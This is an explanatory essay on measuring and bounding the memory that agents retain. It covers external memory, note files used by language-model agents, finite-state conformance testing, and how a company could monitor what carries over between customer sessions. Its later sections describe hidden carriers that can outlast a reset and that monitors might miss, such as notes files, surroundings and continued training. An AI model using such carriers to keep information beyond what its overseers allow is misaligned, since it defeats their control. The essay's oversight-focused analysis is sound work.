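Peshkin and colleagues trained agents to use an external memory rather than programming them to. They call the approach stigmergic, from a term in the study of insects for how the results of an animal's activity prompt further activity. The policy itself is memoryless. Its input is the environment's observation plus one or more external bits, and some of its actions change those bits.

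There are two ways to add such actions. The agent can set or clear a bit as a separate action, which takes a step, or it can choose a move and new contents for the whole memory at once. The second way takes fewer steps but needs many more possible actions. With two moves and eight bits, it needs 512 rather than 18. Peshkin and colleagues used separate actions in their experiments. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) later used their method as a baseline, but with combined actions to make the comparison fair.

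One task was the cart problem with five positions, where each trial is a single round trip from the unloading point. The optimal trial takes nine steps, eight to move and one to change the bit at the loading point. Peshkin and colleagues trained agents with two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, for 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. They stopped any trial that reached four times the optimal length and gave it a reward of −1. Under both algorithms, most runs reached nine steps and stayed there, though a few later got worse.

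When Peshkin and colleagues added a second loading point and punished the agent for picking up its load at the wrong one, VAPS still came close to the best policy every time, but SARSA didn't. An agent that is still exploring sometimes loads at the wrong point by accident, even when its policy is otherwise good. SARSA then penalises every choice that led there, including correct uses of the bit, while VAPS mostly penalises the unusual choice. An agent may therefore fail to use an external memory even when it needs only one bit.

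Under Dann and colleagues' definition, a successful cart in these experiments has a capacity of one, the same as a cart that ignores the bit. Counting only the policy's own memory states therefore misses the one bit that its success depends on.

### Two states and a tape

One external bit can at most double the number of states. With an external memory of unlimited size, the number of internal states hardly matters. A Turing machine is a finite controller that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. A universal Turing machine can carry out the computation of any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine needs only two internal states.

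Shannon's construction turns any machine with *n* states and *m* symbols into one with two states and at most 4mn + m symbols. The new symbols record the old machine's state as well as its old symbols. When the old machine would move to a neighbouring cell, the new one shuttles back and forth between the two cells and transfers the recorded state a little at a time, so it never has to carry more than one bit. A machine with ten states and four symbols becomes one with two states and up to 164 symbols. (Shannon also proved that one state isn't enough.)

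The number of controller states limits how much the controller itself can carry from one step to the next, but not what a system with external memory can compute or how much of its past it can retain. The number of symbols limits how much the system can write at each step, so a machine with 164 symbols can write at most 7.4 bits per step.

Real storage is finite, so the bound K × E ≥ C still applies, but it is hardly a restriction, because a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents. A language model with a finite context is a finite-state machine by itself, and a folder of files gives it something much like a Turing machine's tape.

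### Artifacts

Memory outside the network doesn't have to be a device that someone built for the purpose. A robot can carry a cue in the position of its hand, and a walker leaves footprints. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a formal account of such cases. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier, different observation. In symbols, *o* is an artifact of *o′* if, whenever the agent observes *o* at step *t*,

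P(Oₜ′ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1 for some earlier step t′

One example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page to mark her place. In the model, she can see a folded page only after seeing an unfolded one, so the fold is an artifact of the unfolded page.

Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns any history *H* that has more than one observation and contains an artifact. It guarantees a sequence *H′* with one observation fewer that is just as informative about the next observation:

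I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

The artifact implies the observation it refers to, so that observation can be removed from the history. Removing it shortens the history but doesn't reduce its entropy, because an observation that the others determine with certainty adds zero bits. The token in the corridor instead saves memory because the agent can see it at the moment of the turn.

The definition also fits the corridor awkwardly. Junction two always comes after junction one, so it is an artifact of junction one even without a token, although it reveals nothing about either cue. A token on the left reveals the second cue but not the first cue or the wall colour. That leaves four possible first observations, so the token isn't an artifact of any of them. Martin and colleagues leave the study of partially informative artifacts to future work.

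#### Paths on a grid

Martin and colleagues also tested whether visible paths reduce the capacity an agent needs. Their agents searched for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell displayed a faint, distinctive pattern of noise, and an agent could see its own cell and the eight around it. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, then started again from the same place. In the main comparison, some agents could see a shortest path to the goal and others saw only the noise.

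The simplest agents were linear learners, which estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels, using between 16 and 576 weights per action. Martin and colleagues trained every version with 30 random seeds. They counted memory as externalised if an agent with a path earned at least as much total reward as a larger agent without one, using a one-sided statistical test at the 5% level.

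Learners with 16 weights per action and a visible path outperformed learners with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the agents externalised at most 48 weights per action. Linear learners with fewer than 256 weights reached the goal reliably with a path but couldn't reach it without one. Some of the neural networks in the study also met the criterion.

In another experiment, the agent itself left a trail, which gradually faded. The reward did not encourage the agent to leave a trail or follow it. Linear learners met the criterion at 256 weights, but the evidence at 400 weights was weaker (significant only at the 0.11 level). The deep networks failed to learn a good policy in this version. Martin and colleagues attribute this to the networks' reliance on stored experience while the environment keeps changing.

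"Capacity" in these experiments means the number of learnable parameters, not the number of memory states. Every agent chose its actions from the current observation alone, so each had one memory state, with or without a path. The number of weights also determined how much of the image the linear learners saw. A learner with 16 weights received the central 4 × 4 pixels, and one with 64 received the central 8 × 8.

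The results are good evidence that a visible path makes a successful policy easier to learn with few parameters. They are weaker evidence about memory, because some marks helped even though they recorded nothing useful about the past. Linear learners with 256 weights met the criterion against learners with 400 weights when they could see either a randomly generated path or a set of geometric landmarks. Marks may help partly by making places easier to tell apart.

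### Written, held and read

An agent may write a lot to external memory but keep only some of it and use even less. To distinguish these amounts, let *F* be the contents of the external memory, *W* what the agent writes at a given step, *M* the agent's internal memory state, *O* the current observation excluding the external memory, and *A* the action.

- Bits written: H(W | F), the uncertainty about what the agent writes for someone who knows what the memory already contains. Writing out the same line a second time adds nothing if the reader could have predicted it.
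- Bits held: H(F), the entropy of the contents at a given moment.
- Bits read back into a decision: I(A; F | O, M), the information the external memory adds about the action, given what the agent sees elsewhere and already remembers.

If the memory starts with known contents and only the agent changes it, it can't hold more bits than the agent has written so far. The agent can't read more bits for one decision than the memory holds. Over several decisions, the total read can exceed what the memory holds, because reading a bit doesn't erase it. For example, a cart that keeps its one bit outside the network reads it on six of every eight moves.

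The agent with the token writes one bit at step 1 and reads it at step 9. The corridor holds the bit between those steps and after the agent has turned. In the grid experiment, the ready-made shortest path holds zero bits because it is the same in every episode, whatever the agent does. The agent's own trail can hold more than zero bits because it depends on where the agent went.

The last definition can miss a memory that the agent uses. If the network also stores the second cue, the token adds zero bits about the turn, even if the network reads the token and ignores its own copy. An experimenter has to move the token to find out which copy the network uses.

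### Notes and files

Language-model agents need external memory because their limited context can fill up during a long task. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models with four and nine billion parameters to keep notes in ordinary files. They used five kinds of task, including shopping, software repair and building websites. Each episode gives the agent a folder it can use through normal shell commands.

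When the context is nearly full, or when one shopping session ends and another begins, the agent must write a continuation file of at most 8,192 bytes. The environment then clears the context and gives the agent the file's location, but the agent has to open the file to recover anything from it.

The limit works out to 65,536 bits, but it applies only to the continuation file, and the agent can keep other notes up to the capacity of the workspace. Luo and colleagues count only the files in a designated folder as memory, but a half-repaired program or an unfinished web page also survives the clearing and shows the agent some of what it has already done.

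How much an agent writes depends on its tools as well as its task. Before training, operations on memory files made up 21.6% of the smaller model's actions. With six special memory commands instead, the share was only 7.8%. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity with ordinary file commands, which models encounter during their original training.

Luo and colleagues also tracked whether the agent opened its own notes. Over 65 episodes of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the trained four-billion-parameter model wrote 337 continuation notes, an average of 5.2 per episode, compared with 1.7 before training. It read 329 of them after exactly one clearing of the context and never opened three. The habit didn't depend on the requirement to write. When the environment cleared the context whether or not the agent had written a note, average success on the five main kinds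 of task fell only from 64.6% to 62.6%.

#### From reading a note to using it

Opening a note puts its text into the context, but the agent may still ignore it. To test whether the contents matter, Luo and colleagues paused episodes at the first clearing and continued each one in three ways: with the agent's own notes, with notes from a different episode, and with no notes. The agents did best with their own notes and worst with none.

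If an agent performs better with its own notes than with notes from a different episode, that is good evidence that it uses information about its own past. If it also performs better with notes from a different episode than with none, the improvement must have another source, perhaps general advice on how to approach such tasks, because those notes record nothing about the current episode. Comparing only full and empty folders would therefore overstate how much the agent relies on a record of its past.

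The memory used in one of the shopping tasks is simple to calculate in bits. A customer confirms a black phone case rather than a grey one, and later asks for a curtain, available in black or grey, in a colour based on earlier choices. Suppose both colours are equally likely and the agent always words its note the same way, such as "Confirmed color: black". The note takes up 22 bytes, or 176 bits, on disk, but its entropy is only one bit. The agent therefore writes one bit, holds one bit and reads one bit back to choose the curtain.

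Counting the bytes an agent reads would give a very different answer. In one logged episode, the agent noted that a customer had confirmed velvet upholstery. After the next clearing, it issued five commands in a row to search or print its notes, and it looked up the upholstery three more times over the following eight rounds. A byte count would include this fact every time the agent printed it, although rereading it adds no information about the customer.

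Nobody can calculate the entropy of free-form notes in practice, because this would require the probability of every file the agent might have written. Researchers therefore report file sizes and success rates, which are useful, but neither measures how many bits the notes hold or how many the agent reads back.

#### Held but not found

Some agents store many short memories and use a search procedure to pick out a few for each query. A stored memory may never reach the agent, for example because newer and very similar entries rank above it. In *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, Hu, Su and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the content an agent retains from the part its search returns.

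Their method leaves the stored text alone and changes only the ranking. A small model judges which of the retrieved memories should rank lower in future. Each such judgement raises that memory's counter *n* by one, and the system multiplies the memory's later search scores by

1 − λn / (n + κ)

Here λ sets the largest possible penalty and κ sets how quickly the penalty grows. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 2, two such judgements reduce a memory's score by a quarter. Other memories can then move up the ranking, including ones the model has never seen.

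Hu and colleagues tested this on five memory systems and three benchmarks. The main score improved in all 15 combinations, by between 0.70 and 3.37 percentage points, although most of these are single estimates without confidence intervals. Agents can thus score higher while the text in memory stays the same. The number of bits held still changes slightly, because the counters carry information about earlier queries and so are memory too.

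### Entries and bytes

Counting entries is an easy way to compare two external memories, but it can mislead when the entries differ in size. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) withdrew one of their own claims for this reason in *Stateful CARS*. Their memory belongs to a program that draws sequences of actions from a language model and records which continuations, such as issuing a refund without the necessary checks, can't lead to a valid result.

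Shihab and colleagues compared two ways of recording forbidden continuations. One stores a continuation once for all situations of the same kind, while the other stores it separately for each full history. They first claimed that the shared memory was 1.65 times smaller, based on the number of entries. They withdrew the figure because the two kinds of entry take up different amounts of space, and because they hadn't shown that both memories ruled out the same sequences.

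In the new comparison, both memories ruled out 99.7% of the model's probability. The shared memory took 3,597 bytes and the other took 21,924, which is 6.10 times as much (95% confidence interval 5.82 to 6.39).

Switching from entries to bytes explains only part of this change. The ratio of 1.65 matches counts of 455 and 750 entries that Shihab and colleagues report for an earlier variant of the shared memory. The new comparison uses an improved variant with 284 entries, against 753 in the other memory, so the ratio of entries alone is already 2.65. The rest of the change comes from entry size, which averages about 13 bytes in the shared memory and 29 in the other.

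Bytes are a better unit than entries for comparing storage, but the number of bytes depends on the file format, and a program can often compress the same records further. A file's size in bytes, multiplied by eight, gives an upper limit on the bits of information it holds, and the true number may be far lower.

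## Whether these measures limit what an agent retains

A file's size limits what that file can hold, but someone who monitors an agent usually wants a limit on everything it retains. Suppose a company's agent serves one customer after another, and its engineers want to be sure that it carries very little from one session to the next. They extract a machine with *N* states from its network and argue as follows:

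1. The machine acts exactly as the network does on every history tested.
2. The tested histories include all those that matter.
3. The measured state is the only carrier.
4. Information that never affects an action doesn't matter.

Therefore, the agent retains at most log₂ *N* bits.

With 16 states, the limit would be four bits. A random password of eight lowercase letters takes 37.6 bits, so an agent under that limit could not retain one. It could only narrow about 209 billion possible passwords down to 13 billion. Every step of the argument for this limit has a serious problem. Each problem has a decent reply, but the replies mostly rely on knowing how the agent was built.

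### What a finite number of tests can rule out

In 1956, Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out an unknown machine from all possible finite-state machines. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has 1,000 inputs, another machine could pass every test by responding in the same way as the unknown machine to the first 1,000 inputs and differently after that.

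For example, suppose the cart that needs one bit senses only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its controller has two states, loaded and empty. Between the ends, a loaded cart moves right and an empty one moves left.

A faulty controller might also count how many times in a row it has sensed "in between" since loading, and turn back at the fourth. On a line of five positions, only three lie between the ends, so the count never reaches four and the two controllers always act identically. On a line of six positions, the faulty cart never delivers anything. Engineers who tested only the shorter line would report two states, or one bit, for a controller that has five states and can hold 2.3 bits.

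### Conformance testing

Engineers who check software against a specification have a good reply to Moore. If they know an upper limit on the number of states, a finite set of tests is enough. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found a systematic way to construct one, now called the W-method. As Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it, each test has three parts:

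- an input sequence that takes the expected machine to one of its states, with at least one such sequence for every state;
- up to *k* + 1 arbitrary inputs, where *k* is the number of extra states the real machine might have;
- a sequence from a set that can tell any two states of the expected machine apart.

The tester resets the machine before each test and tries every combination. If the machine responds as expected in every test and has at most *k* extra states, it will respond as expected to input sequences of any length.

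Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, proves that *k* + 1 inputs are enough. If the expected machine has *n* states, a real machine that passes must have at least *n* states that the distinguishing sequences tell apart, but some of its other states may still look the same. Putting one arbitrary input before the distinguishing sequences separates at least one more state, unless all states that behave differently are already separated. After *k* such inputs, all of them are separated. The tester needs one further input to check where each transition leads.

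For the cart, the empty sequence reaches the empty state, and the observation "left end" reaches the loaded state. The observation "in between" tells them apart. With no extra states allowed, five tests are enough, after leaving out any that merely repeat the start of a longer one:

- "right end, in between";
- "in between, in between";
- "left end", then any of the three observations, then "in between", which makes three tests.

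Each extra state triples the number of tests, because there are three possible observations.

| Most states the controller could have | Storage ceiling (bits) | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 135 |
| 16 | 4 | 23,914,845 |
| 32 | 5 | about 10¹⁵ |

The faulty controller passes both the 5 tests and the 15 tests. The tests for four states would catch it, because they include "left end" followed by "in between" four times. But only the 135 tests are guaranteed to catch every faulty controller with five states.

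*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives an upper bound on the number of tests of order |S|²|I|ᵉ⁺¹, for |S| expected states, |I| inputs and *e* extra states, and calls the exponential factor unavoidable. Moore's example of a combination lock shows why. A lock with a six-digit combination needs only seven states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from zero to six, but someone who doesn't know the combination may have to try a million possibilities.

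The method can be practical when there are no extra states. Chow checked the design of a graphics command language by hand. The design had seven states and 18 inputs and required about 400 test sequences, averaging four inputs each. The tests found eight errors. In all three of his applications, Chow assumed that the correct machine had no more states than the design.

#### Where the limit on states comes from

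Chow relied on human judgement to estimate the maximum number of states. Vaandrager and Melse object that a tester who can't see inside a machine typically has no sensible way to set a small limit, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. For Koul and colleagues' Pong network, the only certain limit is about 2¹⁰²⁴ states, from the precision of its 32 recurrent units. Nobody could also test a policy's response to every possible image even once, because there are 2⁵⁶⁴⁴⁸ possible greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels.

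Vaandrager and Melse suggest assuming instead that every state of the real machine lies within *k* inputs of a state that the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that the W-method's tests also work under this assumption, which allows for much larger machines. For the cart, the 135 tests would then cover some controllers with as many as 67 states. The assumption makes sense for programming errors that show up soon after an unusual input, but it wouldn't cover a controller that miscounts only after its thousandth delivery, unless *k* were very large.

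Conformance testing also requires control over the observations. One of the cart's five tests is "left end, right end, in between", which can't happen on a real line because the cart moves one position at a time. A trained network that drives the cart perfectly might still respond strangely to this sequence and fail. If the tester leaves out impossible sequences, the proof no longer applies as it stands. Testing is also harder when the policy acts randomly. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to nondeterministic and weighted machines, but a tester who sees only a policy's actions would still have to repeat each test many times to estimate the probabilities.

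The method works well where these conditions hold. For example, if engineers build a cart policy with a memory of 16 codes and feed it the three observations directly, a computer running 1,000 tests per second can finish all 24 million tests in under seven hours. If the policy passes, they have proved that its behaviour needs only two memory states.

Even this doesn't prove that the policy retains only one bit, because the tests compare only behaviour. A policy with 16 codes can behave exactly like a two-state machine while using its spare codes to count its deliveries, up to seven. The tests show that the behaviour needs only one bit, but they don't lower the limit on what the policy retains. That limit is still four bits, which the engineers knew before testing because they had built the memory that way.

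### Histories that matter

The engineers might reply that they only need to know how the agent responds to the sequences it will meet in use. They can estimate this by sampling. If the extracted machine and the network agree throughout 3,000 independently chosen episodes, the engineers can be 95% confident that the two disagree in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes of the same kind.

This may be good enough for replacing the network with the machine. It is weaker as a limit on memory, because memory can matter most in rare situations. The machines that Koul and colleagues extracted for Breakout lost the action that starts the second board, which is needed only once in a game. Also, for a company with 100,000 sessions a day, one in 1,000 is still 100 sessions a day.

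Averages in bits have the same weakness. Suppose an agent normally remembers nothing, but memorises a random 20-bit number in one episode out of 1,000. This adds only about 0.03 bits to the average entropy of its memory. An average is therefore a poor measure of the most that a policy could have kept about one particular customer, although it is the right measure of how much memory the policy typically uses.

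The sample also covers only the conditions under which the engineers collected it. A new kind of customer, or a longer line for the cart, can lead the agent to use memory that no earlier episode required.

### Lower limits from behaviour

Behaviour is much better evidence that an agent has memory than that it lacks it. Suppose the corridor agent turns correctly at junction two in 20 independent runs, with the second cue chosen at random each time. An agent that had lost the cue would get all 20 right by luck only about once in a million attempts. We can therefore conclude, without looking inside the network, that the cue almost certainly survived somewhere.

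This is why Dann and colleagues call their lower bound independent of the implementation. The bound applies to any agent that acts the same way, whether its memory is a recurrent network or a notebook. Their theorem also implies that if one bit about the first step affects the turn at junction two, the memory had at least two possible states at every step from the first to the eighth. An observer can therefore infer memory during the blank steps, even though the actions in those steps show no sign of it.

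An agent's behaviour can't set an upper limit on what it retains. If the agent turned correctly only half the time, it might have lost the cue, or it might have kept the cue without learning to use it. Even a perfect description of its behaviour would fit an agent that also remembers the wall colour without using it. An upper limit has to come from how the agent is built, for example from a list of 16 codes or a maximum file size. An extracted machine with *N* states helps show how much memory the behaviour needs, but it doesn't limit how much the agent retains.

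### A limit by construction

Suppose the company's agent has an internal memory of 16 codes, which the engineers reset between sessions. The agent can also write to a notes file of fixed size, 4 kilobytes, and the engineers log every change to it. If nothing else carries information, the calculation is short:

| Carrier | Most it can hold (bits) | Survives the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Internal code | log₂ 16 = 4 | no |
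| Notes file | 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 | yes |
| Both together | 32,772 | only the file |

An analysis of the internal memory alone would give a limit of four bits, which is too low by a factor of more than 8,000. It would also measure the wrong memory for the company's purpose, because those four bits are lost before the next session. The file carries over, and it has room for 871 of the eight-letter passwords.

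If the agent is a language model, it may be able to read less in one session than its file holds. For example, a session might load at most 1,000 tokens of notes, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token holds at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so one session can get at most about 16,600 bits about the past from the notes, however large the file is. A later session can load another part, so this figure doesn't limit what the file retains.

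These are upper limits, and actual notes probably hold much less. Their advantage is that they hold whenever the list of carriers is complete, regardless of which histories the engineers tested, how well an autoencoder worked or what the network learned.

#### Completing the list of carriers

Listing every place where an agent keeps information is the hard part. In one of Li and colleagues' control experiments, the measured code held about one bit in a task that required two, because the network also kept a continuous hidden state. An agent's work can also carry information. If a coding agent leaves a half-finished program in its folder, the list must include that program as well as the agent's notes.

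The network's parameters are also a carrier if training continues while the agent is in use. Dann and colleagues assume that learning has mostly ended and treat the policy as fixed. If learning continues, a session could change the parameters and so affect later sessions. Collins and colleagues measured an average of about five bits per parameter, so a network with a million parameters could store roughly five million bits. Engineers can remove this carrier by keeping the parameters fixed, which is easy to check by comparing the parameter files before and after a session.

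The surroundings are the hardest to account for. Martin and colleagues note that their agents came to use visible paths without being designed or given an incentive to do so, so an agent's builder may not know that it relies on something in its environment. A physical robot moves objects, and its cameras can later see where it left them.

An agent's designers can at least narrow such routes. Martin and colleagues treat the agent's input as a fixed filter on the full set of signals. In their example, a robot's camera takes larger images than the robot can process. The agent can't use whatever the filter removes as external memory.

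Li and colleagues built a robot policy along similar lines. The part that decides what to do receives only the measured code and a coarse symbolic description of the current observation. A separate controller without memory turns the decision into movements, using the full observation. The exact position of the robot's hand can therefore affect the choice of slot only through the coarse description. With extra supervision about the task during training, all 32 runs of this design passed the sufficiency test. They carried 2.03 to 2.09 bits before the grasp, when the task required two, and 1.00 bit afterwards, when it required one. The robot succeeded in 96% to 100% of trials. This is fairly strong evidence that a policy can do well even when its designers block the obvious ways for information to bypass the measured code, although the task was small and simulated.

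The engineers can also check the reset by emptying the notes file, restoring the surroundings and running the same session after two different earlier sessions, with the same random numbers. If the reset works, the agent's actions should be identical in both runs. A difference proves that something survived the reset, but the test can miss information that survives without changing the actions, so the engineers still need to inspect the code that performs the reset.

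### Information that is idle now

The claim that unused information doesn't matter is partly right. If a fact can't change any action after any history that could occur, nobody who knows the agent only through its actions can learn that fact or suffer from it, though someone who copies the notes file still can. But tests can show only that a fact hasn't affected the agent's actions so far, or that it doesn't affect them in one task, not that it never could.

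Within a single task, the memory requirement already deals with part of this problem, because it counts the corridor agent's idle cues but not the wall colour.

If a tenth step requires the agent to name the colour of the wall, the requirement rises by one bit at every step from the second onwards. A network that had kept the colour all along would have a surplus of one bit in the original task and none in the new one, even though its memory contents are the same in both. The surplus disappears because it depends on what the agent might later be asked to do.

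In a real example, Li and colleagues' robots stored extra bits about an object's mass. These bits went unused only because no decision in the task depended on the mass, and they could easily be useful in a new task.

A language-model agent normally faces new tasks, because almost any question from a user is one. The shopping agent that noted the colour of a phone case had no use for the note until the customer asked for a matching curtain. If an engineer had measured memory only up to the purchase of the case, the colour would have looked irrelevant.

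One reasonable response is to include such questions in the tests. After each session, a monitor can ask the agent about earlier customers and record what it gets right. This reveals some idle information, but it again gives only a lower limit on what the agent retains, because an agent that fails to answer a question might succeed if the question were worded differently or if it looked in another part of its notes.

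The more reliable response is to delete what the next task doesn't need. Deleted information can't affect a later action, so a complete reset makes the claim about unused information true in practice. But nobody knows in advance what the next task will need, and an agent that forgets every customer can't help a returning one. If the company wants the agent to keep some notes, it has to count the notes file's full capacity as a possible influence on later sessions.

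### What a monitor can still learn

The measures are more useful for comparing agents than for setting an upper limit on what an agent retains. For example, a company that replaces its agent with a new version can check whether the new one relies more on the past by feeding both versions the same recorded histories and comparing how much the past changes their action probabilities. The histories must be the same because each version would generate different ones if it acted by itself, and the number of bits could change for that reason alone.

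Extracted state counts are less suitable. A rise from 11 to 30 between two versions would mean very little by itself, because Danesh and colleagues extracted machines of both sizes from one Space Invaders network. The engineers would need to extract machines from each version several times at the same settings, and to disregard any difference no larger than the variation within one version.

Monitors can also look for dependence on history where there shouldn't be any. For example, how an agent treats one customer shouldn't depend on who came before. To check this, the engineers can run the same session many times after each of two different earlier sessions. If the agent approves a refund in 50% of runs after one and 60% after the other, about 200 runs of each are enough to make the gap two standard errors wide. A lower limit on what the agent retains is enough here, because a single reproducible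 difference proves that something passed from one customer's session to the next, however much else the agent remembers.

Comparing a lower limit from behaviour with an upper limit from construction can also reveal which carrier to monitor. Suppose the agent correctly repeats a random six-digit order number from the previous session. The number takes 19.9 bits, so it couldn't have come through the 16-code memory even if the reset had failed. The engineers can then empty the notes file and repeat the test. If the agent can no longer repeat the number, the file was the source. Otherwise, they have missed a carrier or there is a second copy.

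If engineers suspect that an agent is reading information from its surroundings, they can change the surroundings instead. Martin and colleagues define an "artifactless copy" of an environment, which has the same observations, actions, rewards and possible transitions, but different probabilities, so that no observation guarantees that an earlier one occurred. They prove that every environment with artifacts has such a copy. An agent that repeats the order number in the original but not in the copy was probably reading it from its surroundings. Asking for a specific fact is a better test here than comparing overall scores, because changing the surroundings can also make the task harder.

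Once the engineers know which carrier matters, they can log it. For a notes file, this means saving its contents at the end of every session and recording which parts the agent opens in the next. The saved copies show what was available to later sessions, and the record of opened parts shows what the agent could have learned from the file. Finding someone to read the copies is harder than storing them, since 1,000 copies of a full 4-kilobyte file take up only about four megabytes.
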